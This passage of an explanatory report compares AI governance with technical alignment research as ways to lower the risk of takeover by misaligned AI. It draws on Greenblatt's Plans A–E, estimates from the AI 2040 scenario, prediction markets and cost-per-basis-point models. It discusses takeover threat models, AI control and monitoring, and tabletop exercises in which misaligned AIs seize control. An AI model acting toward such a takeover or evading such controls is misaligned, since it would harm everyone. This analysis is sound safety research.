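| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Blank | Assumed | Share of experts who expect a reduction, not its size |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Blank | Not separated | 8 points for misalignment, from an unspecified package |

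## Has anyone put governance and technical success on one scale?

The closest thing to a common scale comes from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The paper describes five ways of handling the risk of AI takeover, ordered by how much political will they need, meaning how much governments and companies would have to be willing to sacrifice to reduce AI risk. Greenblatt also estimates the chance of takeover under the plans. Because the estimates are all of the same outcome, they show how much a strong agreement would reduce the risk, and how much research would have to improve to reduce it equally without one.

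| Plan | Who is prepared to act | What that buys |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years of slow, controlled progress, with heavy spending on safety |
| B | The US government | One to three years for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | The two to nine months by which it leads its rivals |
| D | A small team inside the company | A little computing power for safety research |
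| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He would concentrate on raising political will only in a Plan E world.

The other end of the scale helps to explain that conclusion, which looks odd next to the 7%. The head of the think tank CeSIA, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and moving from Plan D to a strong international agreement lowers it by another 38. It makes sense to start with these small teams if they really do reduce risk nearly as much as a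 treaty between great powers.

The scale doesn't separate governance from technical alignment, though. In Plan D, a small team does technical work, but it needs a company that will give it computing power and act on its findings. Plan A is an international agreement, but most of its ten years would go into research.

### The 2026 revision

In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the US and China carry out a version of Plan A. Greenblatt is one of its six authors. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to slow AI development, inspect each other's data centres and make nearly all AI research public. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, then arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

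Eli Lifland, another of the authors, wrote a supplement comparing the plans, and Hamamoto (2026) summarises its estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*. The supplement gives the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. The table below subtracts that chance from 100% to show the risk of a takeover. The supplement also adds a Plan C+, in which the US government regulates its own companies without a deal with China.

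| Plan | What happens | Length of the dangerous period | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown with open research | About 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation and measures such as export controls buy time | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
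| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at close to full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

The "dangerous period" runs from when AI can do all the coding to when it could take over. Lifland alone estimated its length, the risk and the chance of a great future, assuming that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range across five of the authors, including Greenblatt. Lifland has very little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The supplement gives no separate estimates for a sixth option, Plan S, which would halt frontier development indefinitely.

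Greenblatt has become less optimistic about Plan A. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he now puts takeover risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D. Plan A therefore cuts the risk by about 58% relative to Plan D, compared with 84% in his 2025 estimates. An 84% cut would need a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse. His figure can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 19% or Lifland's 28%, because a catastrophe need not be a takeover and the three may be assuming different levels of competence in carrying out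 the plan.

80,000 Hours also gives the authors' odds of Plan A "or something like it" as 5–20%, slightly higher than the supplement's 3–15%, possibly because the wording is looser. Both ranges are low compared with the forecasts for a US–China treaty, but Plan A requires far more than those treaty questions do.

Kokotajlo soon changed his view of how likely adoption was. In an interview with Lawfare on 3 August 2026, he called the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and the favourable responses to it from OpenAI and Anthropic very encouraging. The 80,000 Hours interview took place on 27 and 28 July, just as the letter came out, so the 5–20% estimate probably doesn't reflect the letter.

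He also told Lawfare that he regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, because China is more likely to take an offer seriously from a country that has already accepted some of the burdens. In the table's terms, he expects Plan A, if it happens, to follow Plan C+.

### What one percentage point of adoption is worth

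Suppose for simplicity that the world will follow either Plan A or Plan D. The overall risk is then:

> Overall risk = P(Plan A) × risk under Plan A + [1 − P(Plan A)] × risk under Plan D

On Greenblatt's newer figures, each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.45 − 0.19 = 0.26 percentage points (26 basis points). On his 2025 figures, the same shift lowered it by 0.38 points. The estimated benefit of the same political achievement therefore fell by nearly a third in about nine months because one person changed his mind.

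The table below shows the effect of raising the chance of Plan A from 5% to 20%, the two ends of the authors' range. It also shows how far research would have to lower the risk under Plan D to have the same effect if the chance of Plan A stayed at 5%.

| | Greenblatt, 2025 | Greenblatt, 2026 | Lifland, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under Plan D | 45% | 45% | 75% |
| Risk under Plan A | 7% | 19% | 28% |
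| Fall in overall risk per point moved | 0.38 points | 0.26 points | 0.47 points |
| Overall risk with a 5% chance of Plan A | 43.1% | 43.7% | 72.7% |
| Overall risk with a 20% chance of Plan A | 37.4% | 39.8% | 65.6% |
| Risk under Plan D that would do as well | 39.0% | 40.9% | 67.6% |
| Proportional cut in Plan D's risk | 13% | 9% | 10% |

Quadrupling the odds of a verified agreement between the US and China is therefore worth about as much as research that makes the default race 9–13% less dangerous. That is surprisingly little research progress for such a large political change, and it is well below Adam Gleave's estimate that a median level of safety effort of all kinds roughly halves the risk.

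The bottom row also varies less than the rest of the table. Lifland thinks Plan D is far more dangerous than Greenblatt does, yet their figures imply nearly the same exchange rate between politics and research. Someone who thought both risk estimates were ten times too high would expect a tenth of the benefit from each point of adoption, but would still need a 9% cut in Plan D's risk to match the 15-point increase. So people who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is could still agree on this comparison if they agree on the proportion of the risk that Plan A removes.

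The calculation favors research by assuming a 95% chance that the world follows Plan D. The scenario's own estimate is only 25–50%, and a technique that helps only in Plan D does nothing if the world takes another course. At 25–50%, research would have to lower the risk within Plan D by 0.5 to 1 point to match one point of adoption, and by 8 to 16 points to match all 15. A technique that also worked under the other plans could match adoption with a smaller reduction.

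The calculation is also generous to governance because it assumes that without Plan A the world would get Plan D, the worst of the main alternatives. A government that comes close to signing a verified agreement would probably do something about AI even if the talks failed. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by 0.47 points, but moving it from Plan C+ to Plan A lowers the risk by only 0.27. The other 0.20 comes from moving from Plan D to Plan C+, which needs no foreign partner.

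The effect of a better plan also depends on which outcome is measured. Moving a point from Plan D to Plan A lowers Lifland's estimate of takeover risk by 0.47 points but raises the estimated chance of a great future by only 0.32 points. Under Plan A, Lifland's estimates leave a 30% chance that humanity avoids a takeover but doesn't get a great future. Plan B and Plan C+ have the same 25% chance of a great future, although takeover is slightly less likely under Plan B. Sabotaging China's AI programme could start a war, and the scenario's authors also worry about how much power Plan B would give the US president.

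### How much of Plan A is technical work?

Extra time for safety research doesn't fully explain the falls in risk. Between Plan D and Plan C, the risk drops by 15 points while Lifland's dangerous period grows by only about five weeks. The period grows by at least six months between Plan C+ and Plan B, but the risk drops by only 5 points. Much of the benefit evidently comes from how companies use their time and computing power, and a company could move from Plan D to Plan C without any new law.

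Plan A gives researchers about five more years than Plan D, but they still have to solve alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if only humans did the research, even a decade would probably not be enough. He hopes developers will first build systems in which separately trained AIs monitor one another, then use better training methods and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to produce honest AIs at the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment, thinking perhaps a hundred times faster than people. If the early steps fail, researchers won't have trustworthy AIs for the later ones.

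His team has seen in tabletop exercises what a slowdown without enough research could look like. It has run about 100 of these exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A, and on average they went much better than the others. But in roughly two of those ten or so, the countries restricted computing power without making research public. Few people could work with the most advanced AIs, and alignment research made little progress for several years. Then a new US administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. These games show a believable way for an agreement to hold for years and achieve almost nothing, though players' choices aren't evidence of how often this would happen.

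The timing of an agreement also affects how much research it makes possible. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reconstructs the scenario's reasoning that a later slowdown allows more useful safety work because more capable AIs can help with it. That holds only if the AIs available before then are fairly safe to use with existing control methods. Kokotajlo, however, wants to start regulating early because a breakthrough could set off a race while negotiators are still talking. A year of slowdown could therefore affect risk quite differently in 2027 than in 2030, even under identical rules.

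Nate Soares, whose 77% risk estimate came up earlier, doubts that the research in Plan A would succeed. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes him as expecting humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in attempting the plan, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down frontier development. Soares therefore sees most of Plan A's benefit in a further political decision, while Kokotajlo sees it in the research programme that the first political decision makes possible.

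Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure once Plan A is in force is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. Better technical work could also prevent that. The 26 points between Greenblatt's Plan D and Plan A therefore result from both policy and research, like the 24 points in Gan's model.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

CeSIA's head uses Greenblatt's figures to reach nearly the opposite of Greenblatt's 2025 conclusion. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that if political will makes the difference between a 45% risk and a much lower one, people should try to increase it, and that Greenblatt's framework wrongly treats it as fixed. The post estimates that the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people decide how strict AI policy will be, and says most of these people have never had a serious conversation about losing control of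 AI.

The argument that research isn't the main constraint is that companies don't use measures that already exist. In SaferAI's ratings of how AI companies handle risk, the highest scorer, Anthropic, gets 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. The post also quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will find the time to carry out.

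These ratings support the argument only in part. They suggest that a company could improve a great deal without new ideas, but copying others would add 24 points, which is less than the missing 41%. The ratings also measure risk management rather than risk itself. The post concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, but argues that a harder problem needs more time and therefore more political will.

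In its summary, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* goes further and says that a serious international regulatory regime, "or even just national", would probably remove most of the risk. Greenblatt's 58% and Lifland's 63% support that for an international regime. But the nearest figure for a national one is Lifland's for Plan C+, which cuts the risk by about a quarter, from 75% to 55%.

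The author discloses a conflict of interest, since CeSIA does the kind of advocacy that the post recommends. The numbers behind the argument also come from very few people. Greenblatt and Lifland wrote the scenario together, and Greenblatt commented on a draft of the post, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Greenblatt has an excellent record of forecasting AI capabilities, and he came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest. But nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeover, and he changed his estimate for Plan A from 7% to 19%.

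A bigger gap is that none of the estimates covers what advocacy achieves. Raising the chance of Plan A from 5% to 20% would lower the risk by 3.9 points, but neither Greenblatt nor Lifland estimates how much work that would take, or whether advocates could do it at all. The post cites a count of about 56 full-time advocates and 203 researchers in US AI governance. If those advocates together raised the chance of Plan A by one point, they would lower the risk by 26 basis points, or nearly half a basis point each. If they raised it by a hundredth of a point, they would lower the risk by about 0.005 basis points each. The published estimates give no basis for choosing between these two figures.

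The post's evidence on persuasion is mixed. Forty members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number has doubled about every five and a half months. But only around three of them have gone on to push for action, and nobody has worked out how much of the increase came from advocates and how much from the AI models themselves. In Canada, a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed a statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. But long doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations in one study. CeSIA's head infers that one meeting with an official achieves almost nothing, and that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

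More concern about AI might not lead to Plan A, either. The post reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments, the EU pushed harder for technological sovereignty, and safety seemed to become a lower priority. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that a presidential candidate who promised to take over the AI companies could easily win more support than one who promised a slowdown. If advocacy moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan B, Lifland's estimated chance of a great future would rise by 0.15 points, less than half the gain from moving it to Plan A. The researcher Richard Ngo has warned that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can speed up the race, for instance by inspiring people to found new AI companies. The post concedes some of this but argues that advocates now have specific requests to make, such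 as support for enforcing the code of practice under the EU AI Act.

Greenblatt's position seems to lie between the two conclusions. According to thezvi, he said in July 2026 that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it was worthwhile. One of his reasons was that a partial or badly executed version would still help. If he is right, considering only Plan A and Plan D understates what advocacy could achieve, because a campaign that fails to get a treaty might still produce some verification or transparency.

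### A market on why AGI might turn out well

A set of prediction markets on Manifold approaches the same comparison from the other direction. Traders assume that AGI has turned out well and bet on the reason. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome* sets coordination beside technical explanations, using broad tags, several of which can apply at once. Its prices in May 2026 were:

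| Tag | Price |
|---|---|
| Brakes hit | 52% |
| Huge alignment effort | 49% |
| Slow and gradual capability gains in AI | 48% |
| Alignment relatively easy | 41% |
| Capability limit in AI | 40% |
| Non-AI technology | 38% |
| New AI paradigm | 35% |
| Enhancing human minds or society | 28% |
| Brakes not hit | 28% |
| Major capability limit in AI | 20% |
| Well-behaved AI with bad ends | 14% |
| Alignment unnecessary | 14% |
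| Alignment extra hard | 3% |

The tags in the top two lines can both apply, so the narrow gap between them doesn't show that governance is more likely to succeed. The prices add up to 410%, so traders expect about four tags to apply. "Brakes hit" and "Huge alignment effort" could describe nearly all the same futures, as they would under Plan A, or almost entirely different ones. Some prices are also inconsistent with each other. Either somebody hits the brakes or nobody does, so those two tags should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 80%. "Brakes hit" also needn't mean governance, because companies might slow down voluntarily.

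The prices also can't show how much either kind of work helps, because the market covers only futures that went well. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 40%. If somebody hits the brakes in 30% of all futures, a price of 52% implies the chance of a good outcome is 69% with brakes and 27% without. If somebody hits them in half of all futures, the same price implies 42% and 38%, a much smaller difference.

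The estimates from the AI 2040 supplement can be turned into a figure of the same kind. If we multiply the midpoint of each plan's range of odds by Lifland's chance of a great future under that plan, Plan A accounts for about 22% of the great futures that arise from the five plans in the table. Plan D accounts for about 21%, although it is roughly four times as likely. Plans A, B and C+, in which a government gains time, together account for about 61%, not far from the market's 52% for "Brakes hit". This agreement is weak evidence, since the midpoint of a range isn't any author's actual forecast, and "great" and "okay" may not mean the same thing.

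The market takes its definition of "okay" from an earlier market by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The future must reach at least 20% of the maximum attainable value, and people alive now must not die or suffer some other awful fate. A world that avoided an AI takeover but fell short of the 20% threshold would count as a success in Greenblatt's estimates but not in the market.

Yudkowsky's version asks traders to choose among specific stories instead of tags. In March 2026, traders on a Manifold copy of the question, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, gave 1.2% to a story in which early AGIs realise they can't align their own successors and work honestly with humans on the problem. Yudkowsky warned that listing many happy endings doesn't make one more likely, because the list leaves out many ways to fail. Traders in the original market also couldn't bet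 against an option they thought was overpriced, so somebody made a duplicate on Manifold that allowed it.

All these markets will be hard to settle, and if AGI kills everyone, nobody will be able to settle them. One trader on Manifold expected people to start arguing about which outcome had occurred while the AI was neither quite AGI nor quite aligned, and to believe wrongly that the danger had passed.

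## What do estimates of the value of extra policy work say?

Neither Greenblatt nor Lifland estimated what advocacy achieves per dollar, and nobody else seems to have done so for AI policy in particular. Several people have estimated what extra money or labour would achieve, but their figures either give the reduction in existential risk from work much broader than AI policy or give only an intermediate result, such as the effect on an election.

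### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Many estimates for whole fields use a framework that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy created and that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, turned into a scoring system. It rates a problem on scale (how much good it would do to solve it), neglectedness (how little money or labour already goes into it) and solvability. 80,000 Hours first scored solvability by qualitative judgement and later redefined it as the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. With that definition, the three parts multiply into the quantity a donor wants:

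> Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle term is solvability, the share of a problem's harm that doubling the effort would remove. This might be 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow. 80,000 Hours put each term on a logarithmic scale, with two points for every factor of ten, so that users could add scores instead of multiplying them.

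A problem's score depends on how broadly it is defined. Narrow problems tend to score higher, because people can pick a promising part of a broad field and score only that. For example, "passing a reporting law in one state" would look far more solvable than "AI governance", but solving it would remove much less of the risk.

### One score for both fields

In 2017 Wiblin published a profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours with a score for each part. The organisation later updated the inputs, and a staff member quoted the new ones in reply to OmariZi's forum question about why some problems ranked above others.

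| | 2017 profile | Later summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe within 100 years | 1–10% (scale: 15 out of 16) | About 10% |
| Money spent on the problem each year | $10 million (neglectedness: 8 out of 12) | About $100 million |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling the effort | About 1% (solvability: 4 out of 8) | About 1% |

Both versions cover technical and policy work together. The later summary says explicitly that the $100 million covers both, and the 2017 profile recommends both technical research and research into how governments should respond.

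The single solvability score doesn't reflect any of the differences between Wiblin's comments on technical research and on policy work. He thought the problem would ultimately need a technical solution, and that technical research had plenty of money but too few researchers. He also wanted more people in policy, but warned that it was easy to do more harm than good there, for example by persuading governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals.

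Neither 80,000 Hours nor anyone else appears to have ever scored AI policy separately, and 80,000 Hours has stopped featuring numerical scores. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains its ranking in prose, and 80,000 Hours sorted its problem profiles in mid-2026 into groups such as "core problems" and "emerging priorities". The AI entries are mostly dangers, such as power-seeking systems and extreme concentration of power, so governance as a whole has no rank.

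80,000 Hours' advice on policy careers is also qualitative. Its *AI policy in the US government* lists as one advantage that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. It lists as one drawback a higher risk of accidental harm than in most other governance careers, and warns that people may never find out whether a policy they helped enact did any good.

### From a score to basis points

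The later summary has enough numbers for a rough conversion:

> 10% risk × 1% of that risk removed = 0.1 percentage points = 10 basis points

Doubling a budget of $100 million a year costs an extra $100 million a year. If one year of doubling is enough, the score implies a reduction of 10 basis points per $100 million. But the risk covers a century, and the summary doesn't specify how long the doubling has to last. If it has to last ten years, the figure falls to 1 basis point per $100 million, and if it has to last the whole century, the figure falls to 0.1.

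The table below changes one assumption at a time. The range for solvability is one step of the 80,000 Hours scale in each direction.

| Assumption | Range | Basis points per $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None changed, doubling lasts one year | – | 10 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% to 10% | 1 to 10 |
| Years of doubled spending required | 10 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Share of the risk removed by a doubling | 0.1% to 10% | 1 to 100 |

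Solvability makes the most difference, unless one takes the century-long reading seriously, and it is the input with the least evidence behind it. Grant records show roughly what a field spends, and surveys have asked about the chance of catastrophe, but the 1% solvability figure is a judgement that 80,000 Hours itself called highly uncertain. The figure stayed the same while estimated spending rose tenfold. This could reflect a belief that each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, or it could be that nobody reconsidered the figure.

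The joint score is even less useful for comparing the two fields. Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about two-thirds of the roughly 300 people then working on AI risk did technical research, while the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy. Suppose the $100 million was divided the same way. Doubling both budgets would remove 10 basis points in total, but we can't tell from the score how many of them each budget would remove.

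| Share of the 10 points due to policy | Policy, per extra $10 million | Technical, per extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.5 basis points | 0.75 basis points |
| A third | 1 basis point | 1 basis point |
| A tenth | 0.3 basis points | 1.35 basis points |

The numbers 80,000 Hours published are consistent with money spent on policy work doing twice as much good as money spent on research, or less than a quarter as much.

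### How far apart can two problems be?

A limit on how much tractability (another name for solvability) varies between problems in general could narrow the range. Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that tractability varies by a factor of about 100 at most.

Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. He assumes logarithmic returns, so each further doubling solves about the same share. A problem ten times less tractable would then need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, he would expect humanity's chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis to be much higher than 10%. A problem ten times more tractable than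 the baseline would be almost completely solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare among large, neglected problems. Most problems therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling.

The 1% that 80,000 Hours gave AI risk is at the bottom of this range. If Kwa is right, the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower.

His argument is most useful when two problems differ greatly in scale. Someone who thinks one problem is 300 times larger than another can't easily claim that tractability makes up the difference. But governance and technical alignment aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so their scale is the same. The choice between them depends on tractability and on how much others already spend, and a hundredfold range in tractability is far too wide to settle it.

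Kwa also lists exceptions, which might include both fields. A problem can be highly intractable if nobody has a plan of attack, and one commenter on his post cites the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that there is no promising angle of attack on the core of the alignment problem. Returns can also depart from the logarithmic pattern. Another commenter notes that going from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a COVID-19 vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal. Legislation could easily work like this, since extra votes for a bill don't change the law unless the bill passes.

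Another difficulty is that policy work might have a negative effect. According to a third comment, Luke Muehlhauser, who has led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, thinks almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do net harm as net good. The 80,000 Hours scores can't record net harm, because a logarithmic scale can't represent negative quantities.

When a grant's possible good and bad effects are of similar size, estimates of its value are very sensitive to the probability of a good outcome. Suppose a grant will either lower the risk by 10 basis points or raise it by 10. If the chance of a good outcome is 50%, the grant doesn't change the risk on average. At 55% it lowers the risk by an average of 1 basis point, and at 60% by 2. Two grantmakers who agree about almost everything could therefore differ by a factor of two because one is 5 percentage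 points more confident that the policy is good. Technical research can also backfire, for instance by making AI more capable, but people usually worry about this less.

### A figure for powerful institutions

The Effective Institutions Project, which works on improving the decisions of powerful organisations, has suggested that spending $100 million a year for ten years ($1 billion in total) could cut existential risk by about one percentage point. That estimate works out to 10 basis points per $100 million, which happens to match the one-year reading of the 80,000 Hours score.

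A commenter noticed that the project's spreadsheet described the effort as lasting a century. If each of the top ten institutions received $100 million a year for 100 years, the total would be $100 billion, and the same percentage point would work out at 1 basis point per billion dollars. The two readings of the spreadsheet differ by a factor of 100.

The commenter then worked through one institution, the Executive Office of the US President. The spreadsheet implied that the effort would halve the risk from this office, but that 40% of the improvement would have happened anyway, so the effort itself would lower total existential risk by 13.5 basis points. The commenter assumed that the effort would cost $10 billion.

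The project team replied that each estimate referred to a single commitment of $100 million to one institution, with the effects counted over 100 years, so the higher figure, 100 basis points per billion, was the right reading. They added that they had built the model mainly to compare institutions, had paid less attention to the absolute numbers, and thought readers should be extremely sceptical of those numbers. The commenter still found the estimate quite optimistic.

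Even if the estimate is accurate, it covers existential risk from every source and institutions in general, rather than AI policy specifically. Better decisions in the White House might help prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic as well as an AI takeover, and the project's headline figure doesn't separate these benefits. A campaign for one AI law could be more cost-effective because it targets the largest risk, or less so because a single law is easier to reverse than a better way of making decisions.

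### What funders and donors have published

Funders and advocacy groups don't appear to have published an estimate of how much any particular AI policy grant would lower the risk. Nuño Sempere's review *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, gives some idea of why. Sempere finds that grant evaluators mostly rely on expert intuition and an unstated bar for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives much of its money to technical AI safety, spends about an hour on each grant.

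The review collects earlier estimates of how much it is worth paying to reduce existential risk by one basis point, which range from about $100 million to more than $70 billion. Sempere thinks people have been answering different questions. Some calculated the value of saving the world, while a funder with a fixed budget needs to know how cheaply anyone can buy a reduction. He illustrates the difference with headphones that he values at $6,000 or more but can buy for under $500.

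Sempere then proposes his own thresholds. He suggests that funders should eagerly fund anything that reduces existential risk for less than about $5.4 million per basis point. They would pay that price if they removed all existential risk by spending everything they have, between $3 billion and $15 billion.

Sempere also calculates a benchmark for technical AI safety research. He assumes that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, that it has between 300 and 10,000 members, and that each has cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. The result is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a median of about $27 million. SoGive suspected that the community had reduced the risk by more than he assumed.

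The review has no equivalent estimate for governance. It mentions that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, might be possible to model, but does not model it. The technical benchmark also includes non-technical work, because Sempere divides the cost of the AI safety community by everything that community has achieved. If Hilton's split is roughly right, a third of those people were working on policy and strategy. The benchmark is also an average over past work, not a marginal estimate.

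The review quotes default inputs from a Rethink Priorities model, a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and mistakenly converts them to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. A 0.6% reduction is 60 basis points, so the correct range is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 80 times as much.

Individual donors have explained their reasoning more fully than the funders. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens (2025) puts policy and advocacy ahead of technical research, mainly because they are much more neglected. He reviews groups such as MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns, but assesses them only qualitatively. He wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He doesn't expect the campaign for a ban to succeed, but considers it the least bad plan, while admitting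 that he has no strong argument for that view.

The year before, he had built a rough model to compare donations to the two fields, and it favoured policy by about three to one. In the model, a donation matters only if it tips the result. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that people would spend only $1 billion on it. A research grant still has some value because both guesses are so uncertain that spending might be close to what is needed. With more pessimistic inputs, policy came out more than 1,000 times better. Research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50%.

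Dickens's model is the most direct comparison of the two fields in terms of money. In this kind of model, the headline probability of solving alignment helps show what an extra dollar achieves, because a probability near 50% means the outcome is nearly balanced and a small contribution could decide it. But Dickens describes his numbers as made up, and he had decided to donate to policy before he built the model.

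### From a campaign donation to an election

The most careful estimate for AI policy covers a single political campaign. In October 2025, Eric Neyman modelled the effect of donations to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the model and examined each input.

The model assumes that the Democratic primary decides the seat, that about 90,000 people vote in it, and that an extra vote costs $300 in New York. Early donations count double because they attract other support, minus 10% because they may lead opponents to raise more. Moving the margin by one percentage point therefore costs:

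> 900 votes × $300 ÷ (2 × 0.9) = $150,000

That point matters only if the race is very close. The model treats every margin from 0 to 30 points as equally likely, gives Bores a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two, and assumes he is as likely to be behind as ahead:

> 1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.1%

So $150,000 raises the chance of winning by about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly $135,000 per point. When Dickens replaced the single values with ranges, he got a 50% interval of $36,000 to $380,000 per point. (He calls this the cost of shifting the vote by one point, but the inputs include the chance of a close race, so it makes more sense as the cost of raising the chance of winning by one point.) Most of the uncertainty comes from the cost of a vote, which researchers could narrow with a few more hours of reading.

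Dickens stresses that a donor ultimately needs more than this number. A full estimate would also cover how one representative changes the laws Congress passes and how those laws change the risk. He left both for later work.

At Sempere's median of $27 million per basis point, $135,000 should reduce existential risk by 0.005 basis points. The donation raises the chance of winning the seat by only one percentage point, so a win would have to reduce existential risk by 0.5 basis points for the donation to do as well. Using the ends of Dickens's interval, the required reduction is 0.13 to 1.4 basis points. On Greenblatt's newer figures, raising the chance of Plan A by about 0.02 percentage points would reduce risk by 0.5 basis points.

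It is debatable whether one of the House's 435 members could achieve that. Dickens thinks the state laws that Bores and another candidate sponsored are far too weak to prevent extinction, although he also thinks Congress needs people who will sponsor bills. Still, people who know Congress could argue about this with evidence, such as how often a single member's bill on a technical subject becomes law. It is hard to imagine a similar argument about whether doubling all AI safety spending removes 1% or 3% of the risk.

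### What the economic models assume

Economists have instead calculated how much a whole country should spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) concludes that the US should probably spend at least 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion. The result depends on how well the spending works, and Jones assumes a figure for that.

In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over about a decade, and money can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part:

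> Remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The high value that US agencies place on a life, about $10 million, accounts for most of this spending. Jones gives no weight to future generations in the baseline.

For a donor, the assumed effectiveness looks very low. With a GDP of $31 trillion, the formula implies that the first $100 million lowers the risk by about 0.0001 basis points, nearly 100,000 times less than the one-year reading of the 80,000 Hours score. The lower starting risk accounts for a factor of ten, and much of the rest comes from the shape of the curve, which makes the first $100 million hardly more effective than the thousandth. In most fields the best opportunities are funded first, so the formula is probably a poor guide to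 small budgets, which Jones didn't design it for.

The conclusion is also sensitive to this assumption. If spending a year's GDP removed a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero. Jones therefore runs 10 million simulations in which the share removed ranges from 0 to 99%, with every value equally likely. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations. The even spread represents ignorance about how effective the spending would be and does not come from a panel of experts.

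Jones also models research and policy as one kind of spending with one effect, although he told Gilson that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research and that international agreements might control AI as they have controlled nuclear weapons.

*The Economics of p(doom)* makes an even stronger assumption. It estimates how much society should pay by comparing a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to be safe but society gives up a fraction of its consumption every year forever. This measures the value of guaranteed safety. The paper infers that the world is colossally underinvesting in AI safety and alignment research, but that follows only if more spending would remove a good part of the risk.

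Converted to the same unit, the available estimates look like this:

| Estimate | What the money pays for | Basis points per $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' later summary | Technical and policy work on AI | 10 if the doubling lasts one year, 1 if it lasts ten |
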